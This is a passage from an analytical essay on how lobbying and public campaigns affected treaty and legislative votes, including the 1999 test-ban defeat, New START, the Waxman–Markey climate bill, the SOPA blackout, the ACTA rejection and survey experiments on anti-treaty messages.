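Clinton began lobbying only in the last days, after most of the senators he needed had committed themselves. On 7 October Richard Lugar, usually the administration's most reliable Republican ally on foreign policy, came out against the treaty. On 12 October 62 senators, including many who planned to vote no, asked to postpone the vote. But cancelling a scheduled vote required unanimous consent, and a handful of conservatives refused to give it. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, told the Senate that a delay would let the White House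 claim victory. Kyl also circulated a legal argument that postponement would in effect keep the test ban in force, because a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. The next day the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answering "present". The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes it as the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

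The counts give a rough upper limit on what the opponents' campaign achieved. About 30 senators opposed the treaty before they received any briefing books, so Kyl and Coverdell needed only four more to block it. They had those four before Schlesinger's lunch, which the Washington Examiner says some people saw as the turning point. His briefings may have helped raise the number of opponents from 34 to 44 and so persuade Helms to release the treaty. But both accounts seem to rely on Kyl's side for the earlier numbers, and a senator who tells a colleague in June that he is opposed may not have made up his mind.

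In *The Real Story* (1999), Kyl denied that tactics or partisanship had decided the matter and wrote that people were looking for hidden motives when the Senate had rejected a bad treaty. Opponents argued that a third of American warhead designs since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to fix problems, that a ban would prevent safety improvements, and that other countries could hide small explosions. Kimball replies that nuclear tests had uncovered fewer than 1% of the roughly 830 defects in a 1996 study, and that a cheating country would learn little from the smallest tests. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories supported the treaty but testified that the program for maintaining warheads without tests would not be complete for years. Several senators took this as a reason to vote no, although the directors wrote the next day that they were confident in the program if Congress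 kept funding it.

These were serious technical disagreements, and some senators surely based their votes on them. But so many wanted a postponement that it is hard to believe all 51 had reached a settled judgement on the treaty. When Lugar announced his opposition, he said that many senators knew little about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Impeachment Drama Act III* blamed distrust between senators and Clinton as much as the treaty's technical flaws. Republicans had tried to remove him from office eight months before.

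The opponents did not need to change public opinion, and would probably have found it difficult. In a 2004 survey that Steinbruner and Gallagher cite, 87% favoured ratification at first, and 84% still did after hearing arguments against it. But few people were following the issue. In 2007, eight years after the Senate rejected the treaty, 56% of Americans thought the United States took part in it, and so had no reason to punish a senator for voting against it.

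Biden expected voters to punish at least one Republican for opposing the treaty. When William Roth of Delaware voted no a year before his re-election campaign, Biden said, "Bingo! That's $200,000 worth of ads." Roth lost his seat, but he was 79 and collapsed twice during the campaign, so his defeat is poor evidence that voters cared about the treaty.

### What the administration gave for New START

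Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It limits each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Helms had left the Senate by then, but Kyl was again the leading Republican critic. The Heritage Foundation opposed the treaty, and its new lobbying arm organised petitions against it. Opponents said the treaty would restrict American missile defences and that the administration was neglecting the weapons it planned to keep. NTI's *Senate Consideration New START*, a briefing written before the vote, identifies these as the main concerns of the Republicans whose support Obama needed.

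The administration dealt with the second concern by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. It added part of that sum in November 2010, while Kyl was still negotiating. Political scientists call this kind of concession a side-payment. It need not change the treaty, so the other country does not have to agree to it. The *ratification premium* study points out that when dovish presidents buy approval this way, weapons spending outside the treaty partly offsets the cuts within it.

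Kyl voted no anyway, but the money gave other Republicans a reason to vote yes. Both senators from Tennessee, where a nuclear weapons factory was due for a new building, did so. The money may also have changed what experts were willing to tell the Senate. The laboratory directors had hurt the test ban in 1999 by expressing caution about future funding, but in 2010 they welcomed the new budget. Robert Gates, the Republican defence secretary whom Obama had kept on, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty throughout.

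Opponents tried to change the treaty's text on missile defence. John McCain proposed deleting language from the preamble that linked offensive and defensive weapons, which would have sent the treaty back to Russia. The Senate defeated his amendment by 59 votes to 37. It then voted 67 to 28 to end debate, with 11 Republicans in favour (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 292*), and approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. Democrats and independents supplied 58, so it needed seven Republican votes and received 13 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 298*).

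Timing helped the supporters, as it had helped the opponents in 1999. They held the vote after the November elections but before the new Senate met, with 47 Republicans instead of 42. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this gave a few moderate Republicans political cover. The timing also meant that Kyl's side could not win simply by waiting.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

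The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to regulate exports of conventional weapons, from tanks to rifles, and to refuse sales of weapons that they know would be used for genocide or war crimes. The National Rifle Association campaigned against the treaty while governments were negotiating it. The NRA told members that the treaty could lead to records of American gun owners. Supporters replied that it governs international trade and leaves domestic ownership to each country. The trade association for American gun makers also opposed the treaty.

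In March 2013, before governments had adopted the final text of the UN Arms Trade Treaty, the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining it. Secretary of State John Kerry signed the treaty in September. The next month, 50 senators, 16 more than were needed to block ratification, told Obama that they would not support it. Obama submitted the treaty to the Senate in December 2016, weeks before leaving office. Donald Trump announced at the National Rifle Association's annual meeting in 2019 that he was withdrawing the American signature.

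Most of the 53 votes in March came from Republicans, who might have opposed a UN arms treaty without any lobbying. The eight Democrats who joined them are better evidence of the gun lobby's influence, since their own president supported the treaty. Many of these Democrats represented states with large numbers of gun owners and could expect calls from people who vote based on gun rights. The treaty's supporters had no comparable group of voters, and no industry like the chemical makers to speak for them.

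### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Opponents of a treaty can also persuade a president to leave it after it takes effect. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left the following June without a Senate vote.

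Conservative groups had been trying to weaken support for the treaty since at least the 1980s, when Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1985 a group promoting the program circulated the Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition's *A Proposal to Promote the Strategic Defense Initiative*, now in the Reagan Library. *A Proposal* states that 83% of Americans did not know of the treaty. That figure is the share who answered no when the pollster Arthur Finkelstein asked 1,005 people in February 1985 whether they knew the United States had a treaty with the Soviet Union "not to protect Americans from a Soviet missile attack".

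The question was loaded because the treaty did not forbid protecting Americans in general, and it allowed each country to defend one site. Someone who knew its terms could honestly have answered no. Better evidence of public ignorance is that 60% of the same sample wrongly thought the United States already had a defence against nuclear missiles.

The coalition also complained that journalists called the program "Star Wars", a name it blamed on Senator Edward Kennedy, and claimed this increased opposition. In Finkelstein's survey, 90% wanted the government to defend Americans against Soviet missiles, but only 38% favoured "Star Wars", while 37% opposed it. A news service report included in the proposal attributes this drop to the label. But the first question was about missile defence in general, and the second was about a program many people could not identify. When Finkelstein asked what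 "Star Wars" brought to mind, 28% mentioned the film and 15% mentioned Reagan's program.

A larger survey in the same folder also casts doubt on the label's effect. In May 1985 Sindlinger, another polling firm, asked 2,318 people whether they would favour a "Star Wars" defence even if the United States had to renegotiate or leave existing arms agreements. 69% said yes, so people could support the program under its unpopular name. The survey was published in a Heritage Foundation magazine, and its questions on Soviet cheating may have made respondents more favourable. To measure the effect of the name alone, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question with different names.

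Despite these polls, the House approved only $2.5 billion for the program in June 1985, not the $3.7 billion Reagan had requested. The proposal itself warned of falling support in Congress and of television advertisements by the program's critics. If the public was still unfamiliar with the treaty 16 years later, that helped its opponents more than it had in 1985, because Bush could leave the treaty without first winning a debate about it.

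### Party, ideology and state opinion

Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, examined the votes on the test ban and New START. National polls question too few people in most states to measure opinion there directly, so Jeong used them to estimate how support varied by age, sex, race, education and type of state, then weighted the results by the makeup of each state's population. Estimated support for New START ranged from about 57% in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80% in Connecticut and Hawaii.

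Jeong then tested how well state opinion and ideology predicted senators' votes. He measured ideology with a standard score that places senators on a scale from liberal to conservative based on all their votes. When the model included this score, state opinion had no detectable effect on either treaty vote. Without it, senators from more favourable states were significantly more likely to vote yes. The correlation between state support and a senator's conservatism was −0.68 for New START and −0.40 for the test ban. Jeong concludes that opinion matters indirectly, because voters elect senators who broadly share their views.

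Senators' votes can reflect differences between states even when some senators vote against what their own states want. Jeong estimates that a majority in every state supported New START, yet 26 senators voted against it. Support was equally lukewarm in Arkansas and Oklahoma, but Arkansas's two Democratic senators voted for the treaty and Oklahoma's two Republicans voted against it. These votes are hard to reconcile with Jeong's description of a senator who follows ideology as a faithful delegate of the voters.

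Because the ideology score is calculated from past votes, it combines a senator's own convictions with pressure from party leaders, donors and constituents. If campaigns had made a senator more conservative over the years, their influence would appear in the model as ideology. Jeong could not separate party from ideology directly, because no Democrat voted against either treaty, but he found similar results among Republicans alone.

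Party-line voting can have causes other than ideology. In December 2012, 38 Republican senators defeated a UN treaty on the rights of disabled people, although Dole, himself a disabled veteran, came to the chamber to support it. LegBranch's *Did Strategic Disagreement Kill the Disability Treaty?* (2012) argues that parties sometimes oppose a measure for strategic reasons. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* similarly concludes that polarisation and electoral politics explain the opposition to New START better than ideology alone. Smith's objection to postponing the test ban vote fits this explanation, since he was worried about which party would appear to have won.

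*Brakeman or booster?* examines 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. It records each possible cause as present or absent and looks for combinations that accompany each outcome. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate was one of several important factors in the decline of American arms control after the Cold War.

### What party leaves unexplained

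Ideology scores are good at predicting the order in which senators will abandon a treaty, but much less useful for predicting how many will. Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* maps the test ban vote by placing senators according to their scores and drawing a line between the predicted supporters and opponents. The line's position has to come from the vote itself, and may run through the middle of the Republican Party on one treaty and along its edge on another.

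Twenty-nine Republican senators voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but only four voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. Lott, Lugar and McCain all voted yes in 1997 and no in 1999. Clinton was president for both votes, Democrats held 45 seats each time, and most senators were the same people with similar ideology scores. Party membership and ideology changed too little to explain the drop in Republican support.

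The campaign against the test ban is one possible reason the Senate rejected it in 1999 after approving the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, but there are several others. The United States had already decided to give up chemical weapons but still relied on nuclear ones. The chemical industry lobbied for the 1997 treaty, while the test ban had no comparable commercial supporter. Clinton had time to bargain in 1997 but almost none in 1999, and impeachment had damaged his relations with Republicans by then. The test ban's opponents created some of these conditions, since they chose when to call the vote and refused to postpone it.

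Campaigns can therefore have the most effect on the few senators near the dividing line between yes and no. A statistical study of 100 votes can easily miss a campaign that won over only the four senators Kyl still needed in June 1999, especially if they were already the most likely to be won over, judging by their scores.

One test suggests that the Republican leaders who opposed New START had little immediate effect on their own voters. CNN polls found that 59% of Republicans supported the treaty just before Kyl said, on 16 November, that he did not think the Senate could deal with it that year, and 50% supported it in mid-December. Jeong found that this drop could have been due to chance, and support in April had also been about 50%. But a month is a short time, and Kyl had talked mainly about the schedule and funding, which gave Republican voters little reason to reject the treaty itself.

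### Lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill

Economists have tried to measure lobbying more directly, using money and market prices. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have limited total American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It aimed to cut emissions by 17% from 2005 levels by 2020. The House passed the bill in June 2009, but it died in the Senate in 2010. Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* that lobbying on the bill accounted for about 14% of all recorded federal lobbying spending at the time.

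Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, without relying on what the companies said. While Congress was considering the bill, traders could bet on whether it would pass, and the price of a bet gave an estimate of its chances. The economists compared that price with the share prices of companies that lobbied on the bill. If a company's shares tended to rise when the bill's chances rose, investors apparently expected the bill to help the company, and if the shares tended to fall, they apparently expected it to hurt the company.

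Meng and Rode then matched these expected gains and losses with lobbying records from mid-2009 to the end of 2010. Companies with more at stake generally spent more, but the relationship between stakes and spending differed between winners and losers. To estimate how lobbying affected the bill's chance of passage, they used a mathematical model of a contest in which each company spends money to shift that chance in its own favour. A company in the model keeps spending until another dollar would bring less than a dollar in expected benefit, so they could infer how effective its lobbying was from how much it spent.

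The model implies that the losers lobbied more effectively, although the winners spent more. The expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, while General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric stood to gain. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that lobbying by both groups together reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode multiplied this 13-point reduction by $467 billion, an estimate of the worldwide climate damage the bill would have prevented, to get an expected cost of about $60 billion.

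By their estimates, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. If lobbying never helped the bill, the probability that lobbying caused the failure, given that the bill failed, is 13 divided by 58, or about 22%, so the bill would probably have failed anyway.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It assumes that the betting price fairly measured the bill's chances, that share prices responded to those chances rather than to other news at the time, and that companies lobbied as the model supposes, with a good idea of what their money would achieve. Meng and Rode never observed a senator changing position. They told Gabbatiss that the losers may have organised better, gathered better information or lobbied more on related issues, but that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

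Lobbying records mostly cover contacts with officials, so the study provides little evidence about outside lobbying. However, if a company with a large lobbying budget also paid for advertisements, the model's estimate of the effect of lobbying could include the effect of the advertisements.

Meng and Rode calculated that a law limiting emissions through permits would face less opposition, and be more likely to pass, if it gave more free permits to selected companies. These permits resemble the concessions that won votes for New START. Meng had found in an earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, that industries entitled to free permits stood to gain more than others. A government that used this method would be paying polluters, in the form of free permits, to drop their objections.

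Karam Kang found a much smaller effect. She also used lobbying records and a model of competing groups, but studied many energy policies instead of one famous bill. She estimated that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points. The two results can both be right, because most energy policies attract far less money than Waxman–Markey did. But the gap between 13 points and 0.05 is a reason not to apply the Waxman–Markey figure to other bills, and especially not to arms treaties, which few companies have a large financial interest in stopping.

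## The 2012 campaigns against internet treaties and copyright bills

In 2012 technology companies and citizens' groups campaigned together against two American copyright bills, an international agreement on counterfeiting and piracy, and a revised telecommunications treaty. Most of the campaigning was public and took place over a few months, so it is easier to date than the lobbying on Waxman–Markey.

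### SOPA, PIPA and their first critics

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films, music and goods. American courts could not easily reach their owners, so the bills would have let the Justice Department obtain court orders against the American companies the sites relied on. As introduced, the bills would have made internet providers block a site's address, search engines remove links to it, and payment and advertising companies stop doing business with it.

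*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traced the debate through 9,757 online stories from September 2010 to January 2012. An earlier version of PIPA passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in November 2010 with backing from Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, kept it from reaching the Senate floor by placing a hold, or formal objection, and did the same to PIPA in May 2011. That year more than 350 companies, trade associations and labour organisations signed a letter asking Congress to act against "rogue sites", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Five major SOPA supporters*.

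For more than a year the bills' critics were mostly specialists. Eighty-seven internet engineers warned senators that the first bill could fragment the system that matches website names to addresses. Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, collected over 300,000 signatures. Patrick Ruffini, a consultant who builds online campaigns for the right, started Don't Censor the Net, and the two groups worked together throughout.

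Companies began to take sides publicly in November 2011, when Google, Facebook, Twitter and others wrote to Congress against SOPA and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, withdrew its support. In December the House Judiciary Committee published a list of SOPA's corporate supporters. A Reddit user responded by proposing a boycott of one of them, the domain registrar Go Daddy, which changed its position the next day. On 14 January the White House, answering petitions with more than 50,000 signatures, said it did not support the bills. The bills had therefore lost some support before the largest protest.

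### The blackout of 18 January

Wikipedia replaced its English edition with a black page for 24 hours on 18 January 2012. Reddit and Craigslist also blacked out their sites, and Google covered its logo and linked to a petition.

Counts of the sites that took part vary widely. *SOPA, PIPA Protest Boosted Awareness, Forced Congress to Shift Support* (Rashid, 2012) gives about 7,000. The organisers at Fight for the Future (2012) list 75,000, and journalist William New's *SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (2012) reports a preliminary count of more than 115,000. The figures differ partly because people counted different things. Creative Commons' *SOPA Plus 10* (2022) says that 50,000 sites went dark and 115,000 altered their pages, often by adding a banner.

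The organisers also supplied the figures for individual people. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012) says 162 million people saw the black page and more than 8 million American readers looked up their representatives. Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) counts the 162 million as page views, which would include repeat visits. It also reports 7 million signatures on Google's petition. New reports the organisers' totals as 10 million signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls, and many people probably did more than one of these.

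The number of calls is the easiest total to check. Spread evenly over 535 members of Congress, 100,000 calls would be about 190 each. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Internet flexes its muscles with blackout* that the office of Dan Lungren, a California Republican, had taken about 100 calls by mid-afternoon, five times as many as the day before, and that almost all the callers opposed the bill. A staff member wrote down each caller's name, postcode and opinion. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which fewer than 100 calls were enough to change some legislators' votes.

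### Legislators before and after

ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* recorded legislators' stated positions on the morning of the blackout and early the next day:

| Position on SOPA or PIPA | Morning of 18 January | Early 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | not yet a category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

No other campaign in the record has such a sharp change in legislators' stated positions that can be tied to a date. At least six co-sponsors withdrew their support in one day, and ProPublica found nobody who newly declared support.

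However, the table mostly shows legislators taking a position for the first time. The number opposed or leaning no rose by 111, but the number of supporters fell by only 15, so at least 96 of the 111 had no recorded position that morning. Some may have already disliked the bills and had no reason to say so until constituents called. ProPublica also relied on readers to send in statements, and far more readers helped on the day of the protest. But its rules understated the loss of support. Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, said he would not vote for PIPA as written, but ProPublica still listed him as a supporter because he remained a co-sponsor.

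The change was also much larger in the House than in the Senate, where a vote on PIPA was due on 24 January. Thoeny (2012), a blogger who copied ProPublica's count on the evening of 19 January, lists 26 supporters and 100 opponents in the House, and 37 supporters and 22 opponents in the Senate. Fight for the Future claimed that at least 36 senators were opposed, up from five at the start of the year. Its count was probably higher than ProPublica's because it included senators who objected only to the current text. PIPA needed 60 votes to get past Wyden's planned filibuster, and its declared supporters were 23 short.

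PIPA's supporters may have been short of votes before the blackout too. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) quotes a New York Times article, written during the protest, as saying that no one expected the bill to get 60 votes. On 20 January Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, postponed the vote, and the House bill stalled as well. The protest almost certainly caused most of the announcements of 18 January, since no other event that day would explain them. It is less clear whether PIPA would have passed without the protest, because Wyden had held up such bills for 14 months and the White House had just declined to support this one.

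### Company money and volunteers

The day before the blackout, Chris Dodd, a former senator who led Hollywood's trade association, said technology companies were turning their users into "corporate pawns" (MPAA, 2012). After the protest, Cary Sherman made a similar complaint on behalf of the recording industry in *What Wikipedia Won't Tell You*.

Technology companies had money at stake, because the bills would have given search engines and advertising networks new duties and legal costs. Their largest contribution to the campaign was probably space on their own pages, which records of lobbying and advertising spending would not include. Google would have charged an outside campaigner a great deal for a link under its logo, if it had agreed to sell one.

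Wikipedia is a different case because a charity runs it and volunteers write it. Before the shutdown, more than 1,800 of them discussed the protest publicly over three days, according to The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's community newspaper. The Go Daddy boycott began with one Reddit user's post, although Reddit's administrators decided to black out the site.

Benkler and colleagues also counted how often the websites in the debate linked to one another. The technology blog Techdirt received 337 links and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received 315, compared with 64 for Google. This suggests that Google did not lead the public argument, but the researchers acknowledge that link counts do not measure private meetings or payments.

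Google and Reddit acted under their own names, and large numbers of people took part without pay, so the blackout as a whole was not astroturf. Dodd's complaint fits Google better if it means that the company used its position to recruit people for a cause that also served its business. Such recruitment is ordinary outside lobbying, though Google did it on an unusually large scale.

The bills' supporters faced the same accusation. Techdirt's *RIAA Totally Out Of Touch* describes Creative America, a group that ran television commercials for the bills, as astroturf set up by Dodd's association. Techdirt strongly opposed the bills, and whether the label fits depends on how openly the group named its sponsor.

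### "Censorship" and the text of the bills

Wikipedia warned readers on its black page that Congress was considering legislation that could "fatally damage the free and open Internet". Other protesters called the bills censorship. Sherman replied that before a site was closed, a court would have thoroughly reviewed the evidence and found the site illegal. He said closing such a site was no more censorship than closing a shop that sells stolen goods.

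His description of the court's role was too generous. The bills allowed temporary and preliminary orders, which judges can issue before a trial, and a foreign owner might never appear to contest them. SOPA as introduced also let copyright holders ask payment and advertising companies to cut off a site without going to court first. Techdirt points out that shutting down a website, unlike closing a shop, can also remove lawful speech. It cites Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog that American authorities took offline for over a year and then returned without filing charges. They acted under existing law, so the case shows the risks of such powers but not what SOPA would have added.

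Sherman had a better point about the claim that websites would have to monitor what their users posted, because the bills contained a section headed "No Duty to Monitor". Techdirt answers that companies had to take "reasonable" steps, that only a court could decide what was reasonable, and that cautious companies might monitor their users anyway. Many protesters presented this prediction about companies' behavior as a requirement of the law.

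Some of the protesters' claims were also out of date. SOPA's sponsor, Lamar Smith, had narrowed the bill in December, and Techdirt concedes that some people angry about the first version did not know this. Days before the blackout, the sponsors offered to drop or postpone the blocking of site addresses, which was the engineers' main objection. Opponents still had some reason to go ahead with the blackout, since the Senate vote was still scheduled and the offered change had not yet been made.

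The supporters also used flawed figures. The Chamber of Commerce said piracy cost the American economy $58 billion a year, and newspapers repeated the number until Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized it in detail that January.

Sherman also asked how many protesters knew what they were opposing: "Was it SOPA they were opposed to, or censorship?" The question again concerns the difference between general and specific support. Most people dislike censorship in principle, and the organisers directed that dislike at two particular bills. Fight for the Future claimed that the vast majority of Americans opposed them, but petitions and phone calls cannot establish that. The 8 million readers who looked up a representative were under 3% of the population. The protest demonstrably made the issue more salient to legislators, who learned that some voters cared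 a great deal about a subject that had previously brought them few calls.

### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) would have set common standards for enforcing trademarks and copyright at borders, in court and online. The United States, Japan and the European Union led the negotiations, largely in secret. The EU and 22 of its member states had signed by early February 2012, according to JETRO (2012), Japan's trade promotion agency. However, the EU could not join without the European Parliament's consent.

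In November 2010, a narrow majority of the European Parliament welcomed ACTA as a step in the right direction. In the weeks after the American blackout, thousands of people demonstrated against it, first in Poland and then across Europe. According to the Benton Institute's *European Parliament rejects ACTA*, citizens also emailed and phoned members of the Parliament (MEPs) on an unprecedented scale, and 2.8 million people signed a petition. The signatures came from all over the world, so MEPs could not tell how many belonged to their own voters.

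Business groups lobbied for ACTA. JETRO lists letters from the employers' federation BusinessEurope and a joint statement by 22 industry bodies. The European Commission asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with fundamental rights, and the trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, urged MEPs not to vote until the court had answered (EurActiv, *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy Treaty*). European publishers also wanted to wait (FEP, *European Parliament rejects the ACTA Treaty*). Five parliamentary committees nevertheless opposed the agreement (Jasserand, 2012, *European Parliament*). The trade committee voted against it by 19 to 12 (The IPKat, 2012).

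On 4 July the full Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The European Parliament noted that this was the first time it had used its power under the Lisbon Treaty to reject an international trade agreement. Scrip's *ACTA is wrong way of protecting IP, says European Parliament* (2012) attributes the abstentions to the defeat of a proposal by the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, to postpone the vote. Even if all 165 had voted yes, ACTA would have lost by 478 to 204. According to Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012), MEPs could not amend the text, so those who disliked one section had to accept it or reject the whole agreement.

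The protests probably mattered, since the European Parliament was closely divided before them and was not afterwards. But the two votes were on different questions, and the first was on a resolution with no legal force. The campaign also gave MEPs a chance to use a new power against the Commission.

As with SOPA, some critics of ACTA described an earlier draft rather than the final text. The consumer group BEUC, in *ACTA vote in European Parliament* (2012), objected to a "proposal to have Internet Service Providers (ISPs) enforce copyright online". Leaked drafts had discussed cutting off customers who repeatedly broke copyright law, but the final text only called on governments to promote cooperation between businesses against infringement, while preserving free expression, fair process and privacy. It did not specify what that cooperation should involve. This supports the milder complaint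 of David Martin, the MEP who guided the agreement through the Parliament, that the text was too vague and could endanger civil liberties.

EU officials maintained that ACTA would change nothing in European law and would only export European standards, according to the Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012). The claim was meant to reassure people, but it also left supporters with few benefits to offer voters that might outweigh the risk opponents described.

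No company played the role that Google had played in January. Avaaz, the campaigning group that ran the petition, says it takes no money from companies, and people who demonstrated in the street in the February cold are hard to dismiss as astroturf.

### The Dubai telecommunications conference

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how countries connect their telephone and data networks. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the revised treaty to give governments more authority over the internet. Some European telephone companies wanted websites with heavy traffic to pay for delivering it.

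Google launched a petition in November for a "free and open" internet and gathered more than three million signatures. It told users that governments might use the meeting to increase censorship, and that services such as YouTube might have to pay new tolls to reach people abroad. Google owned YouTube, so those tolls would have been a cost to Google itself. It ran the petition under its own name, so this was corporate lobbying through users rather than astroturfing.

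Google's petition cannot explain the position of the US Congress. The House voted 414 to 0 in August for a resolution against international control of the internet, and the Senate passed a similar one in September. Only the House's 397 to 0 vote for the Senate resolution, on 5 December, came after the petition, and it repeated the position the House had taken in August. Google's officials and others had been warning Washington about the conference for months, but Congress was unanimous and did not need much persuading.

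In Dubai 89 states signed the new treaty and 55 did not. Those that declined included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Kenya and the members of the EU, while Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed. The final text did not justify the campaign's worst fears. Its first article states that the treaty does not address the content of communications, and it does not include the tolls. Hamadoun Touré, the agency's head, had insisted throughout that the conference was not about controlling the internet.

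The American delegation pointed instead to an article on bulk unsolicited messages, which it feared governments could use to justify inspecting content, and to a non-binding resolution that gave governments a role in running the internet. Google's warnings accurately described some governments' proposals, but negotiators had dropped or softened the most alarming ones by the end, perhaps partly because of the threat of a Western walkout.

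### Users, a visible loss and allies in both parties

Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol had to pay for commercials to reach the public, and few people remembered the ads. Wikipedia's readers came to the site on their own, found a black page instead of the article they wanted, and could look up their representative from there. Few advertisers can reach people at the moment they want something, or give them a way to complain on the same screen.

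The blackout also showed people the loss that campaigners warned of. Opponents of a nuclear test ban could not demonstrate the danger they saw in the same way, because nobody could suspend nuclear deterrence for a day. Neither bill would have closed Wikipedia, so the demonstration was misleading in that respect, but it was far easier to understand than a dispute over court orders and network addresses.

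Opposition to the copyright bills also crossed party lines. Of the 122 opponents in Thoeny's copy of the count, 67 were Republicans and 55 were Democrats. Benkler and colleagues found conservative and liberal blogs on the same side, but caution that copyright may be unusual in this way. Neither party had a settled position on it, so a Republican could oppose SOPA without helping a Democratic president, and voters had no party leader telling them which side to take. The campaigners also only had to block legislation. Wyden and his Republican ally Darrell Issa proposed an alternative, the OPEN Act, but it did not become law despite the large number of people who had protested.

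## Experiments and ballot measures that test campaign messages

People who watched "The SALT Syndrome" in 1979 or saw Wikipedia's black page in 2012 were not a random sample of the public, so comparing them with everyone else reveals little about the effects of the film or the protest. A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers split a sample at random, show one group a message and the other nothing or a neutral text, and then ask both groups the same question. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in party, age and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance could explain, the message caused the difference.

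With 240 people in each group and support near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap between the groups of about nine points in either direction. A study of that size would reliably detect a message that moves support by 13 points, but would usually miss one that moves it by three. To detect a three-point effect four times out of five, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, which is more than most of the experiments below had in total. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large gap can be distinguished from chance.

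### Arguments against a nuclear treaty

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested arguments that the American government had used against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, which governments adopted at the UN in 2017, bans its members from having nuclear weapons. The sample was 1,219 Americans in five groups. Three groups read an official argument against the treaty, one read about the views of a social group, and the control group read neither.

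Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no major coding errors and added separate results for women and men. Without any message, 72% of women and 58% of men wanted the United States to join. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, compared with the control group:

| Message against the treaty | Everyone | Women | Men |
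|---|---|---|---|
| The country needs its weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The treaty would undermine the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| A social group's opposition | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

Security and weak enforcement were also the main themes of the campaign against SALT II. In the experiment, either argument could reduce support for a treaty from nearly two thirds to around half. The other two effects are less certain. The margin of error on each figure for the whole sample is about nine points, so the argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have had no effect.

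The figures for women and men are even less precise, because each comes from only about 120 people. Chance could easily produce the 2.9-point rise among men, which Daarstad and colleagues treat as a real and unexpected effect. The evidence that the security argument worked better on women is stronger, but it comes from one study that was not designed to test this, so it is weak support for a general rule about how to persuade women.

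Herzog and colleagues also asked about nuclear weapons in general. The messages reduced support for joining the treaty but had little effect on these broader attitudes. NBC/AP polls in 1979 had found the same gap between support for arms control and support for SALT II, but could not show that anyone's arguments had caused it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons's later reply to the replication, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that both policymakers and anti-nuclear activists took an interest in the result.

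A real campaign would probably move opinion much less, because it would not reach everyone. Suppose an argument lowers support by 17 points among voters who absorb it, but only one voter in six does. National support would then fall by about three points, even if the effect lasted and no one answered the argument.

### What a president's reputation does

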